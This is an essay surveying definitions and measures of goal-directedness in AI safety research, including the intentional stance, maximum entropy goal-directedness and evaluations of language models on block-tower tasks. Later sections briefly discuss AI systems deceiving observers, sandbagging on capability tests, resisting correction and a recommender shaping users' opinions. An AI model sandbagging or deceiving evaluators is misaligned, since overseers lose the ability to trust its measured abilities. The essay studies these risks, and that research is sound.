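Tugby points out that philosophers met the same difficulties when they tried to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what an object would do in various circumstances. Some concluded that dispositions are real properties that explain these facts and can't be reduced to them. He thinks the same could be true of goal-directedness, though he doesn't claim to have shown that every behavioural analysis must fail.

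Some of these cases are less serious if behaviour includes responses to every possible input. A complete description of the cat's behaviour includes what it does when it sees a mouse, a bowl of cream, or a mouse and some salmon together. If it chases the mouse only when there is no salmon, we can infer that it prefers salmon. Douglas Ehring describes a harder case, a bird of prey that wants to kill but systematically misses and usually only wounds its prey. If another bird wanted only to wound and behaved identically in every situation, no behavioural definition could give the two birds different goals, so any difference between their goals would have to be internal.

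### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett ascribes beliefs as well as goals to a system, which allows for it to have a goal and fail to reach it. He distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021, *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*). From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its matter. From the design stance, we assume that its parts work as they were meant to. From the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. A bad chess player wants to win as much as a good one does, but has worse beliefs about which moves will achieve it.

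Dennett suggests that we should move to a higher stance only if it makes our predictions more accurate or easier to produce. In his view, systems that really have beliefs and desires are those for which the intentional stance works well. Shimi and colleagues extend this to goal-directedness, saying that what happens inside a system doesn't matter as long as we can predict its behaviour well enough by taking the intentional stance.

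Suppose a chess program has thirty legal moves and only one saves its queen. Knowing nothing about the program, we would have a one in thirty chance of guessing its move, but if we assume that it wants to win and understands the position, we can predict the move with some confidence. Even without knowing any of its moves in advance, we can also expect it to beat a beginner. Simulating its transistors would give us the same information but take far more work.

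A falling stone has no goal, because ascribing one to it adds nothing to what we can predict from physics. If we say that the stone wants to reach the ground and believes that the quickest way is straight down, we correctly predict that it will fall. But with no more effort, we can use physics to predict that it will take about two seconds to fall twenty metres. We shouldn't ascribe a goal to the marble for the same reason.

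The thermostat is a less clear case. Dennett applies the intentional stance to thermostats. We can say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes it is at 18, but "the heating comes on below 20" is just as short and accurate. Dennett notes that we could reconnect such a simple device so that it regulates speed instead of temperature. This kind of reconnection gets harder as a system becomes more versatile and more sensitive to its surroundings, because the system detects the change and responds to it.

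We can't settle these comparisons by asking people which stance they prefer. In the 1960s, people became emotionally attached to ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning users' statements into questions. Its users naturally took the intentional stance, but that stance predicted ELIZA's answers poorly, while a few simple rules explained everything it did.

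Filan objected that this kind of definition fails once we have a program's source code, because we can then compute what it will do without mentioning goals. A commenter on his post accepted this consequence. Bubbles in boiling water move, grow, split and die much as bacteria do, and the commenter suggested that the only reason they don't seem like agents to us is that we understand how they work. Filan replied that a standard algorithm for choosing between uncertain options still seems to him to be optimising, even though he can fully understand it.

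Dennett's partial answer is that ease of prediction matters as well as accuracy. We can find a chess program's next move by running its code, but if we assume it aims to win, we can immediately predict how a game against a beginner will end. This makes the definition depend on how much effort we can put into predicting. Shimi and colleagues complain that Dennett never says how to weigh effort against accuracy, or how many errors a good explanation may make. Later researchers have tried to address this with numerical measures.

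To count systems that behave identically as equally goal-directed, we have to compare the intentional description with the simplest mechanical rule that would produce their behaviour, whether or not they follow that rule. If we compared it with each system's actual program instead, a mouse that looks up its moves in a table with nearly four million rows would be more goal-directed than a planning mouse that behaves identically, because the planning mouse's program is much shorter.

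### Every behaviour maximises something

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2018) explains why it doesn't work to define a goal as a utility function and call a system goal-directed if it maximises one.

Take any policy at all, and let *h* be a complete history of what the system observes and does. Then define

*U*(*h*) = 1 if the policy could have produced every action in *h*, and 0 otherwise.

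The policy always scores 1, the highest possible score, so it maximises *U* whatever it does. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a utility function that rewards twitching. An even simpler function assigns the same number to every history, so every policy maximises it.

Shah was responding to a common argument that a superintelligent AI would maximise expected utility and would therefore pursue goals. People based this on coherence arguments, which suggest that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reports Shah's reply that every behaviour maximises some utility function but not every behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a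 system goal-directed.

Grace (2021) adds that the definition matters because many possible behaviours pose no threat to humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits all behaviour can't imply that an AI would be dangerous. She also explains why apparently wasteful behaviour needn't count against coherence. An airline hasn't exploited a passenger who paid for a trip they wanted. Similarly, the twitching robot might care about the whole course of events and want exactly the one it produces.

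### Three repairs and what they cost

One way to save the definition is to restrict which goals we allow. Shah wanted to include "human well-being" and exclude "pick actions that start with the letter A", but said he didn't know how to tell such cases apart in theory. Shimi and colleagues take another proposal from a post by Hoagy, which is to consider only classes of utility functions for which the system's available actions systematically affect its expected utility. This excludes the function that treats every history alike, but we still have to choose the class. Richard Ngo argues that coherence has real consequences only if we limit preferences to things that people consider relevant. He prefers to talk openly about goal-directedness, because doing so at least acknowledges the human point of view. If we restrict goals in these ways, a system with a goal nobody thought of might not count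 as having one.

We could instead penalise complicated goals. Recording one of four moves for each of the sixty situations with cheese in a corner takes 120 bits. A utility function that rewards exactly those moves has to contain the same information, so it is no simpler. "Get to the cheese by the shortest route, moving up or down first if there is a choice" gives all sixty moves in one sentence and also works for new positions of the cheese. This is close to the proposal in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, which asks whether maximising a utility function is the best or simplest explanation of what a system does.

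However, a short description of the goal isn't enough. "Twitch" is shorter than any description of human well-being, and so is "choose actions that start with the letter A". We can exclude such goals only by comparing them with a mechanical explanation. "It always twitches" is as informative as "it wants to twitch", so the goal again adds nothing. This comparison makes the repair a version of Dennett's proposal, with a utility function in place of desires. The repair also depends on the language in which we measure simplicity, and Shimi and colleagues consider how to measure it an open question. Filan also worries that a system might fall short of its goal in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code. The goal would then be a poor explanation of the system's behaviour, but he thinks the system should still count as an optimiser.

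The remaining option is to allow only goals about the world, not about the system's own actions. This rules out rewards for choosing particular actions, but a robot's arm is part of the world, so a goal about the arm's position would still make a twitching robot count as goal-directed. Allowing only goals about the system's location doesn't help much either. A mouse that keeps circling through a block of four squares maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each of those squares and 0 to every other. We would have to exclude that goal too, which again means choosing a list of allowed goals.

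This repair may also exclude genuine goals about one's own actions, such as dancing a particular sequence of steps or never lying. Ngo suggests that an agent's goals can concern anything it has a concept of, including its own thoughts and moral rules. But we would probably have to look inside a system to find out which concepts it has.

I think the complexity penalty is the best of the three, because it gives a reason for rejecting the trivial goals instead of just forbidding them. It also makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, since a goal can explain a little of a system's behaviour or almost all of it.

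### Five tests for a definition

Shimi and colleagues collected the properties that people most often associate with goal-directedness, and turned them into tests for proposed definitions. They were reporting other people's intuitions, and did not necessarily share them. A definition should meet these conditions:

- Goals must be more restricted than the set of all utility functions, or be something else altogether.
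- The more goal-directed a system is, the better we should be able to predict it from its goals, compared with a purely mechanical explanation.
- It should also adapt better when its environment changes.
- Its goals should concern longer periods of time.
- It should pursue its goals more efficiently, but needs only a minimal ability to achieve them.

The most widely accepted criterion for goal-directedness is adapting to change. Psychologists and neuroscientists have spent more than fifty years studying the difference between habits, which are inflexible, and goal-directed behaviour, which adjusts when circumstances change. Shimi and colleagues found nobody who denied that a reasonably competent goal-directed system would generalise. The mouse with sixty rows in its table fails to generalise when we move the cheese out of the corner.

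The fourth condition comes almost entirely from AI safety, where many of the feared outcomes involve long-term plans. Neither Dennett nor neuroscientists require it, but it helps distinguish the marble from the planning mouse. Suppose the bowl has a shallow dip on one side and a deeper one in the middle. A marble that rolls gently into the shallow dip will stay there, because it would have to go up before it could go further down. The planning mouse will walk away from the cheese to get around a wall.

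The last condition separates two kinds of competence, the ability to reach a goal in many situations and efficiency in reaching it. The first shouldn't matter much to goal-directedness, because a beginner at chess may be trying to win as hard as a grandmaster is. Efficiency matters more, because a system that wanders around before reaching its goal is harder to explain by that goal. But Shimi and colleagues note a possible counterexample in quantilisers, which pick at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. This is meant to achieve the goal without the side effects of optimising as hard as possible. If a quantiliser still has a goal, goal-directedness may not require maximum efficiency.

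Dennett's intentional stance does well on prediction and adaptation. It does badly on the first test because it relies on the everyday notion of a desire and doesn't specify what can be a goal. Shimi and colleagues think it becomes one of the most promising proposals if we express desires as utility functions and add the complexity penalty, which requires the resulting explanation to be simpler than a mechanical one.

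Several readers doubted the method. Shah thought the discussion of prediction reasonably described what people mean by goals, but that a definition based on it wouldn't reveal much about the risks from AI. A commenter would have started with the arguments for those risks and looked for a definition that made them work, concluding that the arguments were wrong if there was none. Shimi and colleagues hoped that formalizing the common intuitions would be a good way to test the arguments, but that depends on whether the people who made the arguments had those intuitions in mind.

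### Why a structural definition still needs behaviour

Adam Shimi argued earlier that we should clarify goal-directedness entirely in terms of behaviour. People worry about goal-directed systems because of what they might do, such as resist correction or acquire resources for almost any purpose. If we can't tell whether a goal-directed system would behave in a given way, we can't assess that worry, whatever we know about the system's parts.

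In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he conceded that this had made him sound like a behaviourist, someone who thinks that we don't need mental concepts and that nothing corresponds to them. He instead favours the intentional stance, which ascribes beliefs and desires to a system based on its behaviour and circumstances. He still regards a system's internals as evidence of what it will do, and adds that its training data and learning algorithm could be evidence of what it believes.

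The remaining claim is that even a structural definition has to constrain behaviour. If someone defined goal-directed systems as those containing a search with a stored objective, we would still want to know what such systems do, and whether systems without that structure do the same. This claim is weaker than his original one because it gives behaviour a role in choosing the definition but allows two systems with identical behaviour to be classified differently. Some people would also start from structure because they think we reason better about minds than about patterns of behaviour.

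Shimi accepts that his approach would fail if nobody could formalise the range of behaviour. A commenter added that a goal-directed system could deceive observers by temporarily behaving in any way it was physically capable of. Shimi replied that it would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it. That is probably true, so deception doesn't refute a definition based on everything a system would do in every situation. But his reply doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to trust the system before it acts.

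## Measures of goal-directedness computed from behaviour

Under Dennett's intentional stance, a system has a goal if assuming it has one helps us predict what it does. To turn this into a measurement, we must decide which actions a goal predicts, how many mistakes it allows for, and which alternative prediction it must outperform. Researchers make these choices differently, so the same behaviour can get very different scores.

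### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations for a record of what a system observed and did. A device follows a rule that gives the probability of each output, given everything that has happened so far. An agent has a utility function and usually takes the action that is best for it. Each explanation starts with a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

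P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

Since we don't know which goal or rule the system might have, each probability on the right is a weighted average over many of them. In the general version of the method, simpler goals and rules get more weight. If the shortest description of a goal takes ℓ bits in some programming language, its weight is 2^(−ℓ), so every extra bit halves it. A goal that lists all the moves the system made would predict them perfectly but have almost no weight. "Win at Go" has a short description, whereas a mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Orseau and colleagues therefore strongly favour the agent explanation for the network, even when it chooses moves without any tree search.

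A drawback of this weighting is that the device explanation can never score worse than the agent explanation by more than a fixed amount. A device's rule can be any program, including one that takes a goal and works out the best actions, so we can redescribe any agent as a device whose description is longer only by the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to run. But this penalty doesn't count the time needed for planning in the agent explanation, so it could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising goals more heavily, for example by using 2^(−2ℓ). It is hard to see how to choose the right size for this correction.

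They tested a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent explanation had four equally likely goals, one for each balloon, and allowed mistakes at any constant rate. The device explanation predicted each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it, which gives 24 combinations. When a combination first comes up, the device explanation gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. If the triangle goes left, left gets 2/5 the next time that combination comes up, and 1/2 the time after that if the triangle goes left again, so consistent reactions soon become predictable.

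The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
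| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the direct route to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.9 gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The random path gets a 92 per cent probability of coming from a device, even though neither explanation predicts it well, because the method compares only those two explanations.

The results also depend on which goals we include. The four goals did not include "avoid walls", so the method could not use it to explain the path that turned at each wall. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for another. With a single fixed goal, the agent explanation scored 92.1, much worse than the device explanation's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent explanation's score improved to 30.3, and the method classified the triangle as an agent.

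In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections. If a system makes only a single choice between two options, the description of its behaviour is already so short that a goal can't shorten it. The method also considers only what a system does, so it may mistake an object for an agent when the object serves some purpose by chance. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water.

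### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing instead of with a mechanical rule. MEG can be applied even to a single choice.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a short corridor. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see where it is. The mouse takes one step, and the utility function gives 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it misses. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

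If we took the goal to predict perfect behaviour, a single mistake would refute it. MEG instead allows for every level of competence. For each expected utility *u* that some policy could achieve, we take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible:

π*ᵤ* = argmax over π of *H*(π), among policies with E_π[*U*] = *u*.

*H* is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the policy's actions are. By maximising it, we assume nothing about the system except how well it does at the goal. The score is then

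MEG_*U*(π) = max over *u* of E_π[ Σ*ₜ* ( log π*ᵤ*(*aₜ* | *sₜ*) − log(1/*nₜ*) ) ],

where *aₜ* is the action that the system takes in situation *sₜ*, and *nₜ* is the number of actions available. The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the action, and the second how well a random guess does. We average over what happens when the system follows its real policy π, and use whichever level of competence predicts it best.

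For a single decision, the maximum entropy policies all have the form

π*ᵦ*(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*U*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ over *a*′ of exp(β*U*(*s*, *a*′)).

β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β increases, the best action becomes more likely. For our mouse, β = log 2 is the best fit, because exp(β) is then 2 and exp(−β) is 1/2, which gives a probability of 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8 for going towards the cheese.

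The average logarithm for this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, it is log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum. A mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five scores just over a quarter of the maximum, so the score is not proportional to success.

We have to fit β because otherwise the score would depend on the units of utility. With β fixed at 1, the average logarithm for the perfect mouse would be −0.13. If we doubled the utilities to 2 and −2, it would rise to −0.018, although the mouse's preference would be the same. When we fit β, doubling the utilities halves β, which cancels the change.

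### Decisions with several steps

When a system makes a series of decisions, an early action affects which situations it will face later. MacDermott and colleagues deal with this by soft value iteration, which starts from the last step, *n*, and works backwards. It gives each action a value *Q*:

*Qₙ*(*s*, *a*) = E[*Uₙ* | *s*, *a*],

*Qₜ*(*s*, *a*) = E[ *Uₜ* + (1/β) log Σ over *a*′ of exp(β*Qₜ₊₁*(*s*′, *a*′)) ].

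Here *s*′ is the next situation and *a*′ is an action available in it. Ordinary planning uses the value of the best next action instead of the logarithm. The logarithm is close to that value when β is large, but depends more on the other actions when β is small and positive. Replacing *U* with *Q* in the formula for a single decision gives the maximum entropy policy.

An algorithm then adjusts β to make the predictions as accurate as possible. Their accuracy changes with β at the rate E_π[*U*] − E_π*ᵦ*[*U*], the system's average utility minus the model's. The algorithm therefore raises β when the system does better than the model and lowers it when the system does worse. Any local maximum of accuracy is also a global maximum, so these adjustments lead to the right value.

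If we don't know which goal to test, we can specify a class of utility functions, such as those that a small neural network can represent, and search for the one with the highest score. This search can get stuck at a local maximum, so the score it finds is a lower bound on the highest score in the class.

### What the score can and can't distinguish

MacDermott and colleagues prove three propositions about MEG:

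- Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by any number except zero, leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is 0 for a policy that acts completely at random and can never exceed Σ*ₜ* log *nₜ*. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only best policy for the utility function, or the only worst one.
- If the system's decisions can't affect the utility function, the score is 0.

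The first proposition also covers multiplication by −1, which turns a desire for cheese into an aversion to it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as one that always gets it. The best-fitting β is minus infinity for the mouse that runs away and plus infinity for the one that gets the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be accidental. They also offer a version in which policies that do worse than random score negatively, so the mouse that runs away would score −0.69.

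The table mouse, the smell mouse and the planning mouse would all get the cheese every time in this corridor, so all three score 0.69. The formula depends only on the policy, the environment and the utility function, not on how the mouse produces its policy. To tell the mice apart, we would have to include situations where they move differently, such as the larger grid with the cheese away from the corners, where the table mouse stands still. The mouse with nearly four million rows in its table would still get the same score as the planning mouse.

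The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so scores from different environments are hard to compare. Over 100 separate trials in the corridor, the mouse that goes the right way 80 per cent of the time would score about 19, far more than a perfect mouse in one trial. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal, and a longer test can provide more of it.

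### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts at the top left and tries to reach the top right without stepping onto a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind carries it one extra square up. It gets 10 points for being on the goal, −10 on the cliff, and −1 anywhere else.

They first replaced some of a good policy's moves with random ones. With 10 per cent random moves, the policy scored 2.4 for goal-directedness towards the actual reward, and 26.1 towards the best utility function that a small neural network could find. At 50 per cent, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90 per cent they were 0.008 and 0.09.

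They then made the task easier by extending the goal along the top row and the last column, and measured the optimal policy for each version.

| Length of goal region, in squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching a large goal is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it, because many policies would do well. This is why the score for the actual reward mostly falls, although it rises slightly at the end. In the first row, the best function found scores lower than the actual reward, so the search does not always find the best explanation.

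The scores also depend heavily on the kind of mistakes a measure assumes. The optimal policy with a one-square goal scores 37.8, but a policy that moves at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. Maximum entropy policies tend to make minor mistakes and avoid serious ones, whereas random moves are just as common next to the cliff as anywhere else. That probably explains much of the drop. Orseau and colleagues' model assumes that agents make mistakes at a constant rate, so it would fit this policy much better.

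### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard tested the definition on several odd cases. In one, there is no cheese in the grid, so every policy is equally good at getting it. They argue that a mouse wandering at random is then indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese, and that the definition would count any agent as directed towards anything it can't influence. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so its behaviour is as good as any available to it.

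MEG's propositions already cover both the mouse in a grid without cheese and the stone. Without cheese, no decision affects the utility function, so the score is 0 by the third proposition. The stone has only one available action, so its maximum score under the second proposition is log 1, which is 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the third proposition may deal with the stone, but point out that when every policy scores 0, 0 is also the highest possible score. A mouse that scores 0 might therefore still be interested in cheese and be searching the empty grid as hard as it can, much like Scheffler's cat, which waits at a mousehole when no mouse appears. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

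A third case replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the third proposition might cover this too, depending on how we formalise the case. If utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, all policies have the same expected utility. The most random of them is the uniform policy, so the score is 0 by the same reasoning that proves the proposition. If utility also depends on how soon the mouse falls in, its direction may matter and the score can be positive. I don't think this is a serious problem for MEG, because these are different goals and should be able to have different scores.

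### Which goal, and which variables?

MEG does not resolve the objection about how finely we specify a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that a mouse running towards cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want the cheese now or later. Two goals that rank all the outcomes in our test the same way have the same MEG score, even if one is more detailed. We could add a second kind of cheese to separate two of the goals, but there would always be others that the test couldn't separate.

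A version of this problem occurs in CliffWorld. MacDermott and colleagues computed the optimal policy for a goal region four squares long, but that policy normally heads for the nearest part of the region. A utility function that rewards only the nearest squares therefore explains the policy equally well and is harder to satisfy by accident, so it gets a higher score. In the table, the score is 18.9 for the goal used to compute the policy and 35.4 for the best utility function found. When several goals fit the behaviour, MEG tends to be higher for a narrow goal, even if the policy came from a broad one.

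The choice of variables can matter even more. If a utility function can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, which is the triviality problem again. For example, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They avoid the problem by measuring goal-directedness towards other variables, such as the agent's position. But if we leave out the variable that the system pursues, its score can be misleadingly low.

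One of their theorems shows that if an agent's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent must score at least as highly for the earlier outcome as for the later one. A system with a strong goal about next week will therefore show at least as strong a goal about tomorrow, provided that the variables for tomorrow include everything through which it can affect next week. This makes long-term goals easier to detect, because we don't have to look as far ahead, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the system pursues tomorrow's outcome for its own sake.

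We can estimate the system's part of the score from a record of its actions, but we need to run other policies in its environment to work out what to expect from a system with that goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this may take too much computation in complicated environments.

A more basic limitation is that MEG applies only to the situations the system encounters. Two nearly identical policies that differ in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get completely different scores. A goal may also fit the behaviour in one environment but not in another, because it was only correlated with the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might detect this.

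### Would it adapt?

Kenton and colleagues call a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it reaches the side it chose 75 per cent of the time and ends up on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse has a 70 per cent chance of getting it by going right and a 30 per cent chance by going left. An agent that wants cheese would start going left if the cheese were on the left 90 per cent of the time instead. It would also start going left if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice sent the mouse the wrong way 75 per cent of the time.

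We can tell ends from means by breaking the connection between them. Suppose we give the mouse cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The same idea can answer some of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. If the mouse loses interest in cheese when we keep it well fed with other food, it was probably trying to avoid hunger.

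These experiments require more control than MEG does. We have to change one relationship at a time, such as how the cheese's location is chosen, while holding the others fixed. The system also has to be able to learn about the change. For a mouse, that could mean repeating the new situation until its behaviour settles, since a single trial with the ice changed without warning would not be a fair test. The method's guarantee of finding the right agents also relies on stronger assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that we can make any variable depend on its causes in any way we like.

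The rock in the pipe fails this test because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat also fails, because if we replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent but, in general, not the trained policy, since its weights no longer change. A frozen policy might still pass if its inputs included information about the change. For instance, a language model told that two buttons had been swapped could press the other one without any change to its weights.

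I think this is still a behavioural definition, although Kenton and colleagues use the word "mechanism" throughout. They use it for the rules that connect variables, such as how often the mouse slips, rather than for the parts inside the mouse. The test doesn't require looking inside the mouse. A mouse that looked up its moves in a table covering every kind of ice and every placement of the cheese would adapt just as a planning mouse does and get the same classification. If the adaptation comes from retraining, however, we are testing the behaviour of the training process, and two networks that now behave identically could be classified differently because of how they were produced.

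The definition can identify goals that are easy to miss. Some researchers proposed rewarding a recommender system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues argue that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If its designers fit it to data on how people responded to past recommendations, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the predicted clicks, which will change what the system learns to recommend. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the system would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

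But the result again depends on which variables we include. If we leave out a system's real goal, the method labels the goal's immediate causes as goals, and if we leave out a decision, it labels the effects of that decision as decisions. MacDermott and colleagues also object that someone has to choose which variables describe rules. They show that the method finds an agent in one causal model of their cheese example but not in another that is essentially the same. They prefer a continuous score to a yes-or-no answer.

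### Two mice

MEG models one agent in an environment that follows fixed rules. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse that can also smell the cheese. The mice choose at the same time and each responds to the other's decision, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. If the mice are competing and one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer may depend on what the rival expects it to think.

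MEG's propositions don't cover this case. We could give the first mouse a score by holding the second mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the environment. But the score would apply only to that opponent, and might change as soon as the opponent learned something. Methods from game theory can find policies with which each mouse responds optimally to the other, but Rajcic and Søgaard note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

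Kenton and colleagues' method can handle several agents if they have already settled into such an equilibrium. It has trouble when agents share a goal. In one of their examples, a robot helps a human whose utility function it shares, and the method identifies the two as a single agent. It would probably also treat two mice as one agent if both benefit whichever of them finds the cheese.

### Unwilling or unable

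The mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time might have a poor sense of smell and be doing its best, or it might be able to do better and not bother. MEG gives it 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a system uses. Their measure is

GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*_random]) / (E[*R*_able] − E[*R*_random]),

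where *R* is the system's actual reward, *R*_random is what it would get by acting at random, and *R*_able is the most it could get with its abilities. With utilities of 1 and −1, our mouse gets 0.6 on average and a random mouse gets 0. If 80 per cent is the best our mouse can do, its score is 0.6/0.6 = 1. If it could reach the cheese 95 per cent of the time, its score is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67.

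To estimate what a language model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on parts of a task separately. They used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of around 10 per cent. In a separate test, it only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues then simulated the tower task 10,000 times, adding errors from the separate test to the true heights and choosing the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. The average height of these towers was *R*_able.

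There were three other tasks:

- In a test of cognitive effort, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible. The separate tests measured how many arrangements it could think of, how accurately it could evaluate them, and how well it could pick the best.
- In a planning task, it also had to build the towers. Each action had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and each reply had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
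- The last task combined everything, so the model had to measure the blocks before planning and building.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. Even these two seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the results were too uncertain to be sure. Most models were clearly not using their full abilities.

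The most common failure was not measuring enough. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer conversations did not explain the drop in measuring performance.

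The models ranked in roughly the same order on this measure across the four tasks, although the order had little relation to how well they performed. The order was also similar in a test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the measure captures something stable about a model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the two-block tower when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its abilities should have allowed.

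Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory handle cases like the stone and the black hole, because it compares a system only with what it can do. But in both cases the best possible result is the same as the random one, so the formula divides zero by zero. That seems acceptable, since effort can't be tested when it doesn't affect the result.

A more serious difficulty is that we also have to measure ability through behaviour. Everitt and colleagues assume that a short subtask takes less motivation than a long task. They also assume that the model knows how to combine the subtasks, and in three of the four tasks they had to hint that its first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. They excluded runs that a model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, including some where we would most like to know whether it was unable or unwilling. They also left out models designed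 to reason at length before acting, because these often invented the environment's replies. We can therefore infer little from the ranking about such models, or about any released since.

The score also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model can score low while strongly pursuing another goal. For example, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and such a model might take few measurements when building towers because it is pursuing those goals instead. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals saving energy.

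The method would fail if a model deliberately held back on the subtasks too. Arghal and colleagues cite recent research on this kind of underperformance, known as sandbagging. A mouse that could reach the cheese 95 per cent of the time, but did so only 80 per cent of the time in both the task and the test of its ability, would score 1 instead of 0.67. Arghal and colleagues consider the current evidence for deliberate scheming by AI systems limited and often anecdotal. But they argue that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems become more capable, so they combined their behavioural tests with probes of the model's activations.

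## Goal-directedness as internal structure

A mouse that holds back in every test behaves just like a less able mouse doing its best. To tell them apart, we could look for the goal inside the mouse, but that requires defining "having a goal" in terms of how its parts fit together.

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, Mark Xu calls an agent mechanistically goal-directed if we can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. He adapts four of the five conditions that Shimi and colleagues had collected for goal-directed behaviour. The goal should occupy a relatively compact part of the mechanism, and describing the system in terms of a goal should help us predict what we will find inside it. The optimisation process should be able to achieve the goal efficiently and in a broad range of environments.

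He left out the condition about long-term goals. A far-sighted agent may be more dangerous than a short-sighted one, but their mechanisms can differ only in the discount factor, a number that sets how much future rewards count. With a discount factor of 0.5 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. With 0.99, it counts for about 90 per cent. A commenter disagreed and regarded far-sightedness as more a feature of internal structure than of behaviour.

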